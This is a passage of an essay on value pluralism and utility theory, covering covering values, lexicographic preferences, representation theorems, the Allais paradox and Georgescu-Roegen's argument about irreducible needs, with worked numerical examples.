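In the third premise, Ajantaival allowed two possibilities, that one value translates into the other or that both are tools for a third. Covering values suggest another possibility, that both are parts of a third. Originality, clarity and insight, for example, are parts of philosophical talent rather than means to it. Stocker makes the same point about choosing between lying on the beach and discussing philosophy. It may be obvious which would make for a better day, even if comparing the pleasure with the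 understanding directly seems baffling.

Covering values also vary from choice to choice. Pianists are judged on musical talent in a piano competition, but would be judged on elegance of dress in a contest for the best-dressed pianist. If each choice has its own covering value, no single value has to lie behind all the others.

Griffin's super-scale is a different way of resisting the third premise. A hedonist would say that one life ranks above another because it contains more pleasure. Griffin instead derives the amounts of value from the ranking, so the scale can't make the things on it valuable.

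Critics reply that this makes worth to a life the ultimate value, which is monism again. Griffin could insist that worth to a life is only a tiebreaker for values that can't otherwise be compared. But then we would decide moral conflicts on prudential grounds, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers frivolous. Someone who can't decide whether *Guernica* is better than *War and Peace* may reasonably hang a copy of *Guernica* because it will impress her friends, but she shouldn't choose between two moral duties for that kind of reason.

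Tucker argues that the problem is general. Suppose there are two basic kinds of goodness, and we compare options by adding up how much of each they have. Adding a person's temperature to her IQ gives a total that measures nothing. The total of the two kinds of goodness would measure value only if both were components of some more inclusive goodness, and then neither would be basic. If this is right, covering values and Griffin's scale are both super-values, and pluralists who reject super-values have to give up such comparisons.

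Stocker and Chang both deny that they have reintroduced a single value. Stocker thinks the belief that rational judgement must be quantitative is a prejudice, and Chang holds that a covering value can be unified enough to support a comparison while its parts stay distinct. Neither explains very well how the whole determines how important each part is, so Tucker's charge has some force.

But the weighing argument establishes at most Moore's monism, in which there is one inclusive kind of goodness and honesty, kindness and pleasure can each make things good independently. This version loses monism's main practical advantage, which was to turn the weight of honesty into a factual question about happiness. Someone who accepts only Moore's version still has to judge how much goodness honesty contributes, which is no easier than the pluralist's judgement of how much honesty matters.

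### Higher pleasures and doughnuts

Besides the regret that people can rationally feel after a correct choice, pluralists cite Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures. Mill argued that people who know both intellectual and bodily pleasures would not give up the intellectual ones for any quantity of the bodily ones, and concluded that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied". Philosophers call this a discontinuity, meaning that enough of one value outranks any amount of another. Pluralists argue that if the two pleasures were the same sort of thing, enough of the lower one should outweigh the higher.

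Monists reply by appealing to diminishing marginal value. They distinguish the one real value from its sources, such as doughnuts, paintings and books, and point out that each additional unit of a source can contribute less. Suppose the first doughnut contributes 5 units of pleasure and each later one contributes half as much as the one before. The total approaches 10 but never reaches it. If reading a great novel contributes 12, no number of doughnuts can outweigh the novel, even though both are measured in pleasure.

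This works only because the total has a ceiling. Contributions of 5, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on would also keep shrinking, but their total would grow without limit. Four doughnuts would contribute about 10.4 units and six about 12.3, more than the novel. The monist needs doughnuts to lose their appeal fast enough. That is believable for one sitting but less so for a doughnut a week over many years. Griffin adds that people may rank some amount of one thing above any amount of another even if they never tire of the second.

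Mill's wording makes the discontinuity harder to establish, though. He wrote of any quantity of the lower pleasure that the chooser's "nature is capable of", and a person can eat only a limited number of doughnuts. If a lifetime's supply would bring 10,000 units of pleasure and the pleasures of the intellect 20,000, experienced judges would answer as Mill says even if there were no ceiling and no difference in kind. We therefore can't tell from their answers whether there is a discontinuity or only a very large difference in amount.

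It is also unclear whether Mill was a pluralist. If the judges only detect which pleasures are better, something about the pleasures makes them better, and there may be at least two basic goods. If the judges' preference makes a pleasure better, Mill held a preference theory, in which many things have value but their value comes from one source.

### Love, respect and amounts

Christine Swanton and Elizabeth Anderson argue for pluralism on the grounds that it is fitting to respond to valuable things in different ways, such as nurturing some, respecting others, and loving, preserving or protecting others still. According to Swanton, a monist can explain these differences only by how much value each thing has, and this is a mistake because the reason to respect one thing and protect another isn't that the first is slightly more valuable.

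Anderson gives the example of parents who think of their love as directed at an "aggregate child collective". They would have to be willing to sacrifice one child for a large enough benefit to the others. Chang reports a related worry that if one unit measured the value of both a child and a beach holiday, it seems a parent's feelings about losing them should differ only in strength.

Swanton's claim about what monists can explain seems too strong. A doctor treats a broken leg with a cast and a fever with rest, both for the sake of health. Similarly, a hedonist can say that children and holidays bring happiness in different ways, and that people get the most happiness from both by loving their children and merely enjoying their holidays. This reply is weaker as an account of what love is like, since parents don't experience love as a technique for producing happiness. But Mill had already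 distinguished the value that justifies an attitude from what the attitude is about.

Anderson also concludes that choosing among such goods doesn't generally require ranking them on a common scale, only giving each its due. This reasonably describes a parent dividing an evening between two children, but it helps less when both are ill and the parent can sit with only one.

### A life with too much pleasure

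If there are several basic values, one very modest rule for combining them is Strong Pareto: if one option is better than another in some respect and at least as good in every other, it is better overall. Chang's case of a life thrown out of proportion by extra pleasure is a counterexample, if Chang has described it correctly.

In *Dimensions of Value*, Hedden and Muñoz give a numerical example in which only pleasure and meaning matter. One life scores 50 on each, while another scores 100 on pleasure and 50 on meaning. Strong Pareto implies that the second life is better, but Chang thinks it may be worse because it is unbalanced.

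Their first answer is that if imbalance makes a life worse, then balance is a respect in which lives can be better or worse, and the scores left it out. They suggest scoring it at minus two times the difference between the other two scores. The lives become (50, 50, 0) and (100, 50, −100). The second is now worse in one respect, so Strong Pareto no longer implies that it is better. If we add up the scores, the first life wins by 100 to 50, because each point of pleasure in excess of meaning adds one point and subtracts two. Awkwardly, making the second life less pleasant would improve it in one respect. But Chang can hardly object, having held that it might improve the life overall.

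Their second answer keeps the two values but changes how they combine. If a life's overall value is the sum of the square roots of its scores, a life at (49, 49) gets 7 + 7 = 14, while a life at (100, 0) gets only 10, although its scores have the higher total. Balance matters under this rule because an extra point adds more to a low score than to a high one, but more pleasure always makes a life better. The original two lives score about 14.1 and 17.1, so under this rule the more pleasant one is better and Chang's verdict is wrong.

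The first answer would be too easy if anyone could invent a new value whenever Strong Pareto gave the wrong result. Hedden and Muñoz try to prevent this by defining a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad, and to which overall value responds. For example, closeness to the right amount of risk-taking is a dimension of virtue, but willingness to take risks is not, because too much of it is recklessness. They admit that the definition is fuzzy. Requiring overall value to respond to each dimension also comes close to making Strong Pareto true by definition, since anything that can increase without improving the whole, other things being equal, doesn't count as a dimension. So their defence is more advice about how to list values than a discovery about value, though it is good advice for anyone who wants to combine them.

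Strong Pareto needs careful wording too. Suppose a trip to the beach is cheaper than brunch with friends, and in every other respect the two are unranked, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The beach is better in one respect and worse in none, but Strong Pareto doesn't imply that it is better overall, because it isn't at least as good in the other respects. A stronger principle, which requires only that the beach be no worse, leads to a contradiction with transitivity. Let x+ be slightly better than x, and let y be unranked against both:

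| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First respect | y | x+ | x |
| Second respect | x | y | x+ |
| Third respect | x+ | x | y |

A is better than B in the third respect and unranked against it in the other two, so A is better overall under the stronger principle. By the same reasoning, B is better than C and C is better than A, which forms a cycle that no utility function can represent. Hedden and Muñoz therefore keep Strong Pareto and reject the stronger principle.

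Strong Pareto doesn't settle any of the conflicts that make pluralism difficult. It doesn't rank a life at (100, 50) against one at (50, 100), since each is better in one respect. The square-root rule ranks them as equally good and places every other pair of scores in the same complete and transitive ranking. Pleasure and meaning can both be ultimate values under this rule, because the total is calculated from them and need not be what makes either worth having. A pluralist can therefore accept a single overall ranking. But the rule works only if a point of pleasure and a point of meaning are comparable, and it is one of many rules consistent with Strong Pareto. Monists may also need such a rule if their one value has several irreducible qualities, as Mill's pleasure may.

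## When a ranking can be written as one function

The square-root rule for pleasure and meaning starts with a function and derives a ranking. Usually we have the ranking and want to know whether any function fits it. With finitely many options, completeness and transitivity are enough. But if pleasure and meaning can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, there are infinitely many possible lives to rank, and the two conditions may not be enough. Fama and Miller's finance textbook claims that they are enough even then, which Varma (1989) calls "totally false" in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*.

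### Continuity and Debreu's theorem

Fishburn notes in *Ordinal measurement* that a complete and transitive ranking of a countable set of options always has a utility function. A set is countable if we can list its members as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ends. We can construct a utility function by assigning 1/2 to the first option on the list, 1/4 to the second, 1/8 to the third, and so on. An option's utility is the sum of the numbers assigned to the options it beats. If A beats B, then by transitivity A also beats everything that B beats. A's sum therefore includes all of B's sum plus the number assigned to B, so A has higher utility. Options that tie beat the same options, so they have the same utility.

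When quantities vary continuously, there are too many options to list. For these cases, the economist Gérard Debreu added a third condition in the 1950s, called continuity. It requires that if x is strictly preferred to y, then every option close enough to x is strictly preferred to every option close enough to y. Debreu proved that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of such options has a utility function.

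The economist Mark Dean proves a small version of the theorem in his lecture notes (*Utility Maximization 2*), and the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Whenever x is better than y, some third option lies strictly between them in the ranking. Suppose none did. Then the midpoint of the line from x to y would have to be at least as good as x or no better than y. Replace x with the midpoint in the one case and y in the other, and halve the line again. The two ends close in on a single point, which by continuity is at least as good as x and also no better than y. But then y is at least as good as x, which contradicts the assumption.
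2. Pick out the options whose quantities are all fractions. We can list these, so the token method gives them utilities, and there is one as close as we like to any other option.
3. Use the fractional options like the marks on a ruler. Give every option the utility of the highest marks it reaches (strictly, the smallest number that none of those marks exceeds). If x is better than y, steps 1 and 2 put at least two marks of different heights between them, so x gets the higher number.

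A ranking can lack continuity and still have a utility function. Suppose someone scores options by their kindness and adds 1 if they involve no lie. An honest option with no kindness scores 1, so it beats an option with a kindness of 0.5 and a lie, however small the lie. If the lie disappears, the second option scores 1.5 and wins. The order of the two options reverses abruptly, but the scores are still a utility function. According to Fishburn, a utility function requires a countable set of options that can serve as marks, so that whenever one option ranks above another, some mark lies between them or ties with one of them.

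### Honesty first, kindness to break ties

Mill allowed that a person might have several principles in a fixed order of precedence. Suppose honesty always decides, kindness counts only when honesty is equal, and both vary continuously. This lexicographic ordering is complete and transitive. It isn't continuous, because any extra honesty, however slight, outweighs a hundred points of kindness, but kindness decides once the difference in honesty reaches zero. Discontinuity alone doesn't rule out a function, since the bonus for not lying also caused a jump. But no function can represent this ordering, and Dean gives the standard proof.

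Write (a, k) for an option with honesty a and kindness k, and suppose that some function u represents the ordering.

1. At every level of honesty a, compare (a, 1) with (a, 2). Honesty is equal, so the kinder option is better and u(a, 2) is greater than u(a, 1). Each level of honesty therefore takes up a stretch of the number line, running from u(a, 1) to u(a, 2).
2. Now take a higher level of honesty, b. The option (b, 1) is better than (a, 2), since honesty decides. So the stretch for b starts above the point where the stretch for a ends, and no two stretches overlap.
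3. Every stretch of the number line contains a fraction, however short the stretch is. Choose one fraction from each. Because the stretches don't overlap, every level of honesty now has a fraction of its own.
4. There aren't enough fractions for this. We can list all the fractions, for instance by the size of numerator plus denominator, but we can't list all the levels of honesty. Given any list of decimals between 0 and 1, write down a new decimal that differs from the first one in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on. It is nowhere on the list. (Using only the digits 4 and 5 avoids trouble with numbers that have two decimal forms, like 0.4999… and 0.5.) So u can't exist.

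The proof uses only two levels of kindness, so it requires honesty to vary continuously but not kindness. If honesty comes in whole points, *h* + *k*/(*k* + 1) is a utility function for any honesty *h* and any kindness *k* from zero up. The fraction stays below 1, so no amount of kindness makes up for a point of honesty. If both values come in whole points from 0 to 10, a simpler function, 11*h* + *k*, also works. It gives the painful truth about the novel a score of 90 and the white lie a score of 40. This is the weighted sum again, with a *w* of 11/12. On a coarse scale, a strict priority for honesty therefore produces the same ranking as a heavy weight on it.

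For choices among certain outcomes, the impossibility is mostly a curiosity, because nobody can distinguish infinitely many degrees of honesty. The pair (honesty, kindness) also represents the ordering, as long as we compare honesty first and use kindness only to break ties. Rizza describes functions that compress such a pair into one number by going beyond the ordinary number line. An example would be honesty plus an infinitesimal times kindness, where the infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every positive fraction. That is one function in a sense, but such a number is hardly more than the pair in another notation.

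### Gambles with something never to be traded

Von Neumann and Morgenstern wanted a function for gambles, or lotteries, whose averages would match a person's preferences. Their axioms, in the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, are completeness and transitivity for lotteries, together with two more:

- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
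- *Independence.* If B is at least as good as A, then some chance of B and otherwise C is at least as good as the same chance of A and otherwise C.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some function on the outcomes represents her as maximising expected utility.

The traveller choosing between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff illustrates why. Continuity ensures that some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is as good as Bangkok, and for her that chance was 3/4. Independence lets us substitute this lottery for Bangkok in any other lottery. A coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff is therefore as good as a 7/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff against Amsterdam, and she prefers whichever gives Cardiff the higher chance.

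A value that a person will never trade breaks Continuity. Let A be dying today, B carrying on as before, and C carrying on with ten dollars more. Someone who won't accept any risk of death for money prefers C to B. But she prefers B to any lottery that gives her some chance of A and otherwise C, even if the chance of A is one in a billion. So no lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.

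An expected utility function can't represent her preferences. Suppose the ten dollars add 1 to her utility and death subtracts *M*. Then a lottery with a chance *p* of death is worth taking whenever 1 − *p* is greater than *pM*, or *p* is below 1/(*M* + 1). If *M* is a million, she should accept a risk just under one in a million. A larger *M* lowers the acceptable risk, but never to zero.

Many people say they would never risk their lives for a small sum of money, whatever the odds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks, these people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death. Few of them would stay on the pavement even after being reminded of the traffic, so it seems likelier that they value life very highly than that they put it strictly before everything else.

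Risk makes the lexicographic proof matter in practice for anyone who really does put life first. In this example, she either lives or dies and gets either ten dollars or nothing, but her chance of death can be any number between 0 and 1. At each chance below 1, she prefers the lottery that pays ten dollars if she survives to the one that pays nothing, and she prefers both to any lottery with a higher chance of death. The same four steps then show that no utility function can represent her preferences over lotteries, whether or not it averages the utilities of the outcomes.

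She can instead have an ordered list of expected utilities, with her chance of survival first and money used only to break ties. Nakamura credits Melvin Hausner with the first theory of this kind, from 1954, and *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a simpler derivation. Living by such a list would be odd, because two acts hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this problem for an absolute ban on killing innocent people. Very many acts have some chance of killing one, so minute differences in that chance would decide almost everything, and the person's other values would almost never matter. A similar dispute concerns the precautionary principle, the policy maxim of erring on the side of caution about catastrophes. Bartha and DesRoches model the principle with lexicographic utilities. H. Orri Stefánsson objects that their theory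 is too sensitive to trivial differences when the harm comes in degrees, as in public health. Bartha and DesRoches replied in 2025, with Daniel Steel.

Trying to fix this by ignoring differences in risk below, say, one in a million makes things worse, because her preferences can then form a cycle. Suppose staying at home carries no risk, a short errand pays ten dollars at a risk of 0.6 in a million, and a longer errand pays twenty dollars at 1.2 in a million. She prefers the short errand to staying at home and the long errand to the short one, because she ignores the extra risk both times. But she prefers staying at home to the long errand, because the difference in risk between those two is above her threshold.

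Independence also has a famous counterexample, from the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a lottery with a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Yet they would rather have 33 tickets in a hundred that pay $2,500 than 34 that pay $2,400, when the remaining tickets pay nothing. If we subtract what the two options in each pair have in common, the first preference requires an expected utility function u for which 0.34u(2,400) is greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.01u(0). The second requires the opposite, so no expected utility function fits both. These people may still have some other utility function. A lottery over three prizes is a set of three chances, which are continuous quantities, so Debreu's theorem applies to lotteries too if the ranking is continuous in the chances. For example, Lara Buchak's theory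 of risk allows the Allais preferences and still gives each option one number, although that number isn't always the option's expected utility.

### Several functions for an incomplete ranking

A single utility function cannot represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas report in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* (2017) that von Neumann and Morgenstern found the completeness axiom, which rules out such gaps, "very dubious" and suggested that a theory without it would need utilities with many dimensions.

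In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962), Aumann developed a theory that keeps a single utility function. If a person prefers one lottery to another, the preferred one has the higher expected utility, and if she finds them equally good, their expected utilities are equal. But a higher expected utility doesn't always mean she prefers that lottery, because she may not have ranked the two. One of the paper's theorems was false as stated, and Aumann published a correction in 1964.

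Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in their own *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, avoid this by using a set of functions. A is at least as good as B exactly when every function in the set gives A at least as high an expected utility. A is better if, in addition, at least one function gives it a higher one. If some functions favour A and others favour B, the two are unranked. They prove that a transitive ranking of lotteries has such a set if and only if it satisfies Independence and a somewhat stronger form of Continuity. (This holds for any finite set of prizes, and for infinite sets that are "compact".)

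Someone might be unsure how much honesty matters compared with kindness, and know only that *w* should be between 0.4 and 0.6. Besides the painful truth and the white lie, she could tell the truth more bluntly, which is just as honest but scores 1 for kindness instead of 2.

| Option (honesty, kindness) | Utility at *w* = 0.4 | Utility at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Painful truth (8, 2) | 4.4 | 5.6 |
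| Blunter truth (8, 1) | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| White lie (3, 7) | 5.4 | 4.6 |

Both functions score the painful truth above the blunter one, so the painful truth is better. One function scores the white lie above both truths and the other scores it below both, so the lie is unranked against either. The lie and the painful truth can't be equally good, because then the lie would be better than the blunter truth, and those two are unranked. Adding functions for all the weights between 0.4 and 0.6 doesn't change the ranking. The gap between two options' scores changes at a constant rate as *w* rises, so an option that scores higher at both 0.4 and 0.6 also scores higher at every weight in between.

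Averaging the two columns gives a function of Aumann's kind. The painful truth and the lie both score 5, and the blunter truth scores 4.5. This function keeps her one preference but adds a tie and a second preference that she doesn't have. Any single function would have to add at least one tie or preference.

The set rules out being blunt but leaves both the painful truth and the lie open, and theorists disagree about how she should choose. Suppose she could also say something evasive that scores 4.9 for both honesty and kindness, so its utility is 4.9 whatever the weight. One common rule permits the evasive answer because neither the truth nor the lie beats it on both functions. Isaac Levi's rule forbids it, because that rule permits only options that come out best on at least one function, and at every weight the truth or the lie scores at least 5. Whether it is irrational to leave options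 unranked is a separate question.

A person's preferences can also be incomplete and involve strict priorities at the same time. McCarthy and colleagues prove that if preferences satisfy transitivity and a strong form of independence, they can be represented by a collection of functions whose values are lexicographic lists.

### Whether any behaviour would fit

Another worry is that a utility function always exists. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes an argument by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, which starts from the observation that any behaviour maximises expected utility for some utility function. Even a creature that just twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to the complete history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. Shah concluded that maximising a utility function doesn't by itself amount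 to pursuing goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the argument as technically sound but defends a connection between the two.

This trick also works for cyclic preferences. The stamp collector who paid thirty cents to end up with her original stamp may have wanted exactly that sequence of swaps. AI Impacts compares her to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and back. The traveller ends up where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her if she wanted to see Paris and come home. The trick can also remove the contradiction in the Allais preferences. If winning nothing feels worse after turning down a certain $2,400, then "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from "nothing".

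None of this conflicts with the lexicographic proof, which concerns a ranking of infinitely many options, most of which nobody will ever face. A person makes only finitely many choices in a lifetime, and if we describe each choice as a unique event, some function will fit them all. But such a function predicts nothing, because we can construct it only after seeing what the person did.

To say something informative, we have to decide beforehand what the function may depend on. Suppose the collector's utility depends only on which stamp she has and how much money, and that she always prefers more money. If she starts with stamp A and *m* dollars, her three swaps require

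u(C, *m* − 0.10) > u(A, *m*)

u(B, *m* − 0.20) > u(C, *m* − 0.10)

u(A, *m* − 0.30) > u(B, *m* − 0.20)

It follows that she would rather have stamp A without the thirty cents than with it, which contradicts the assumption that she prefers more money to less. No function of this kind fits her preferences, so the claim that she has one is false, which shows that the claim has some content.

The same goes for the weighted sum. If someone tells the painful truth about the novel, her *w* is at least 0.5. With a fixed *w*, she should never give up more than a point of honesty to gain a point of kindness. If she does the following week, the formula is wrong, at least with those scores.

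According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such limits can be empirical, if we look for the simplest account that fits a person's preferences as a whole, or normative, if we hold that some differences between outcomes are unreasonable to care about. It seems reasonable to care about regret, but not about having made exactly three swaps. The limits can also be too strict. A function that depends only on how things turn out can't take account of whether someone has kept a promise, since that depends on what she said earlier. Some philosophers accept that expected utility theory excludes no behaviour, and use it to organise what we know about a person's beliefs and desires rather than to test her rationality.

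### What rules out a function and what only complicates it

If the options and their descriptions are fixed, a cycle or a gap in the ranking rules out a single utility function. A set of functions can represent a gap but not a cycle, because the ranking it produces is always transitive. If every function puts A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, then every function puts A at least as high as C.

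No function can represent strict priority for one value when the amount of that value varies continuously and another value breaks ties. The same is true when the value is all or nothing and the priority extends to every chance of losing it. If the options are certain and the value is measured on a coarse scale, a function can represent the priority by giving that value a much larger weight. Jumps like the bonus for not lying rule out only a continuous function, and the Allais preferences rule out only a function that scores a gamble by the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities.

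Holding several intrinsic values doesn't by itself cause any of these failures. A person meets Debreu's conditions if she can rank every mixture of honesty and kindness without cycles or sudden jumps, even if she trades one for the other at a different rate in every mixture. A utility function can then represent her ranking, though it may be too complicated for anyone to write down.

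## Hunger, thirst and other needs that cannot replace one another

The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen argued in *Choice, Expectations and Measurability* (1954) that it is a mistake to treat even wants that seem simple, such as those for food and water, as amounts of a single thing called utility. If he was right, the trouble with reducing values to one function arises even for needs that people share with other animals, and not only for complicated moral values like honesty and kindness.

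### Bread and thirst

The economist Georgescu-Roegen held that wants are irreducible, meaning that satisfying one does not make up for leaving another unsatisfied. Bread can't save someone dying of thirst, and a palace is no substitute for food. Mayumi (1999), in *Studies on Georgescu-Roegen's Bioeconomic Paradigm*, reports that he also ranked wants by urgency. People usually have to satisfy a more urgent want before they feel the next one. Each want can be satisfied, but as soon as people come close to satisfying one, a less urgent one appears. Someone crossing a desert thinks first about water, then about food, and only after eating about making the tent more comfortable.

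According to Mayumi, economists kept only the idea that each want can be satisfied, which became the principle that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last. In *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, 1906–1994*, Maneschi and Zamagni explain that Georgescu-Roegen thought this left out the physical differences between bread, water and coats, because it treats eating, drinking and keeping warm as producing the same output, utility. He also accused economists of an "ordinalist fallacy", the assumption that whenever people can compare two things, they must be measuring some quantity.

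The claim that needs cannot be reduced to one another is separate from the claim that they have an order of urgency, and only the second could rule out a utility function. If one need strictly comes before another and both vary continuously, the ranking is lexicographic and no utility function can represent it. Stahn (2006), in *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen*, confirms that Georgescu-Roegen's attack on utility theory relied on such rankings, and adds that Georgescu-Roegen never finished the argument.

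The example of bread and thirst doesn't support a lexicographic ordering, which has to give one need strict priority over the other. Neither need can replace the other, since water can't save someone who is dying of hunger either. If water always came before food, a starving man who was slightly thirsty would give up a meal for a sip of water. He would do the same if water had priority only until he had drunk enough, because he is still slightly thirsty. Which need is more urgent depends on how short he is of each. The palace example is also doubtful, since someone lost in a blizzard needs shelter before food.

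Strict priority is more plausible between needs and luxuries. *Lexitarian Population Ethics* (Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa, 2026) proposes it for public policy, so that no number of art classes could justify letting someone go hungry. The paper does allow trade-offs between food and medicine.

### Why adding up goods goes wrong

Food and water cause a different problem for utility functions. Many bodily needs are homeostatic, meaning that they have a target level, as body temperature does, and that both too little and too much do harm. Mayumi gives the example of oxygen. People suffocate if the air contains too little, and plants and other organic material burn out of control if it contains too much. Textbook consumer theory usually assumes that more of a good is always better, which is reasonable for money but not for salt.

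Suppose an animal needs food, water and salt, with units chosen so that its target for each is 10. The table compares four states of the animal under three ways of adding up what it has. In the last column, each good counts only up to its target.

| State (food, water, salt) | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Sum with a ceiling of 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 9.5 | 30 |
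| Short of everything (6, 6, 6) | 18 | 7.3 | 18 |
| No water (10, 0, 10) | 20 | 6.3 | 20 |
| No water, surplus salt (10, 0, 40) | 50 | 9.5 | 20 |

An animal with no water is dead, but the plain sum gives the highest score to a dead animal with a lot of salt. Lowering the weight on salt only raises the amount required. If a unit of salt counts for a hundredth of a unit of water, 1,000 extra units of salt make up for all the missing water. (In reality they would make things worse, because the kidneys need water to get rid of salt.)

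Square roots make each extra unit count for less, but the total still has no limit. With 40 units of salt, the dead animal scores the same as the healthy one, and with 41 it scores higher. A ceiling on each good stops surplus salt from making up for missing water, but being well fed still can. The animal that died without water now scores 20, while the one that is short of everything but still alive scores 18.

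### Distance from the target

We can avoid both problems by measuring how far the body is from its targets instead of how much it has. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, do this in a model of how animals learn what to seek. They describe the body's state as a list of levels, h₁, h₂ and so on, with targets h₁\*, h₂\* and so on. They then combine all the deviations into one number, which they call the drive:

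D = (|h₁\* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂\* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

To compute the drive, we take the size of each deviation from its target, whether too high or too low, raise it to the power *n*, add up the results, and take the *m*-th root. If *n* and *m* are both 2, the drive is the straight-line distance from the target. For the animals in the table, it is 0 for the healthy one, 6.9 for the one that is short of everything, 10 for the one with no water, and 31.6 for the one with no water and too much salt. A lower drive is better, so we put a minus sign in front to get a utility function, which ranks the four states sensibly.

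The reward for eating or drinking something is the amount by which it lowers the drive. Suppose an animal has 7 units of food, 6 of water and 10 of salt. Its deviations are 3, 4 and 0, so

D = √(3² + 4² + 0²) = 5

If it drinks 4 units of water, only the food deviation of 3 remains, so the drive falls to 3 and the reward is 2. If it eats 3 units of food, the drive falls to 4 and the reward is only 1. Eating 3 units of salt would raise the drive to about 5.8, a reward of −0.8. So it should drink. But if it then drank another 4 units, it would be 4 units over its water target and lose the 2 points it had gained.

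The utility function stays the same throughout, but the value of a drink depends on the animal's hunger as well as its thirst. If the same animal had only 2.5 units of food, its drive would start at 8.5 and the 4 units of water would lower it to 7.5, so the drink would be worth 1 instead of 2. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that show this kind of interference between needs, in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

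They recommend making *n* larger than *m*, and *m* larger than 1, so that large deviations matter disproportionately. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, an animal that lacks only water has a drive equal to the square of its deficit. If it is 4 units short, the first unit it drinks lowers the drive from 16 to 9, and the last from 1 to 0. The animal also avoids risk, because two certain units of water would lower its drive by 12, while an even chance of four units or nothing would lower it by only 8 on average.

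Keramati and Gutkin prove that, in their model, behaviour that earns the most reward over time also keeps the body closest to its targets, provided that later rewards count for less than earlier ones. This condition is necessary because reward is the reduction in the drive. An animal that goes straight from a drive of 5 to a drive of 3 earns 2. One that first lets its drive rise to 50 loses 45 and then gains 47, which also totals 2. When later rewards count for less, the detour earns less than the direct route because its loss comes first.

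Animals don't always want what their bodies need, though. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, thirsty animals learned to work a key that delivered water to their mouths. The experimenters then switched that key off and introduced a new one. Animals soon learned to use the new key if it delivered water to the mouth, but not if it delivered water through a tube into the stomach, even though that quenched their thirst just as well. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate from taste how much a drink will help them. This may also be why animals like saccharin, which tastes like food but contains no calories. The drive function therefore describes the body's needs, but describes the animal's preferences only as far as the animal's estimates are right.

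### When only the scarcest thing matters

The straight-line distance still lets one need make up for another to some extent. Compare an animal that is 9 units short of water and 1 unit short of food with one that is 6.5 units short of both. Their squared deviations add up to 82 and 84.5, so the first animal counts as slightly better off, although it has almost no water left. If we use fourth powers instead of squares, the totals are 6,562 and about 3,570, and the second animal is clearly better off. (Changing *m* would not affect this comparison. It changes the size of the rewards but not the order of the states.)

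With higher and higher powers, the largest deviation eventually decides almost everything. In the limit, and as long as nothing exceeds its target, the utility of a state depends only on whichever need is furthest from being met. For food and water on the same scale, we can write this as

u = min(food, water)

which means the smaller of the two. An animal with 10 units of food and no water has a utility of 0, and so does one with 1,000 units of food and no water. One with 4 units of each has a utility of 4. No amount of bread relieves thirst under this function, and no amount of water relieves hunger. Economists use such functions for things that are useful only together, like left and right shoes. Mayumi (2009), in *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen*, borrows an example from the ecological economist Herman Daly, in which more timber is useless to a sawmill that is already running at full capacity.

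The minimum is a utility function that produces a complete, transitive and continuous ranking, so the bread example does not show that needs have no utility function. The minimum is a little too strict, since it gives a thirsty animal the same score whether or not the animal is also hungry. Using a high but finite power instead avoids this.

The bread example doesn't refute monism either, because food and water could both be means to a single end, such as survival, even if neither can replace the other. A car needs both fuel and brakes, and no amount of fuel makes up for missing brakes, but both may matter only because someone wants to get home safely. Irreplaceable needs are a problem mainly for a common measure, and only if it has a fixed rate of exchange. Under the minimum rule, the rate varies: a unit of water is worth a great deal to an animal that is short of water and nothing to one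 that is short of food.

Georgescu-Roegen might not have minded that a utility function exists. Maneschi and Zamagni quote him comparing numerical models of preference to photographs, which show three-dimensional objects in only two dimensions. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that people who want bread really want utility, but not to using utility functions.

### Rules of compromise

To use the drive function, we have to choose the units, the powers *m* and *n*, and the targets. The choice of units affects the weights, just as it did for honesty and kindness. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that natural selection may have set the powers and the targets, but we would still need to find out what those values are.

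The biologists Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer found a way to investigate this by giving animals food with the wrong balance of nutrients. Morimoto (2023) explains in *Nutrigonometry IV* that they first measure an animal's "intake target", the amounts of protein and carbohydrate it eats when it can choose freely between foods. They then confine other animals to a single food with a fixed ratio of the two. These animals can change how much they eat but not the ratio, so they have to eat too much of one nutrient, too little of the other, or both. The pattern in how much they eat is called a rule of compromise.

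Suppose the target is 10 units of protein and 10 of carbohydrate, and the only food contains three times as much carbohydrate as protein. An animal that wants to keep its deviations small could stop eating at several points, depending on how it combines them:

| What the animal minimises | Protein eaten | Carbohydrate eaten |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the two deviations | 3.3 | 10 |
| The straight-line distance from the target | 4 | 12 |
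| The larger of the two deviations | 5 | 15 |
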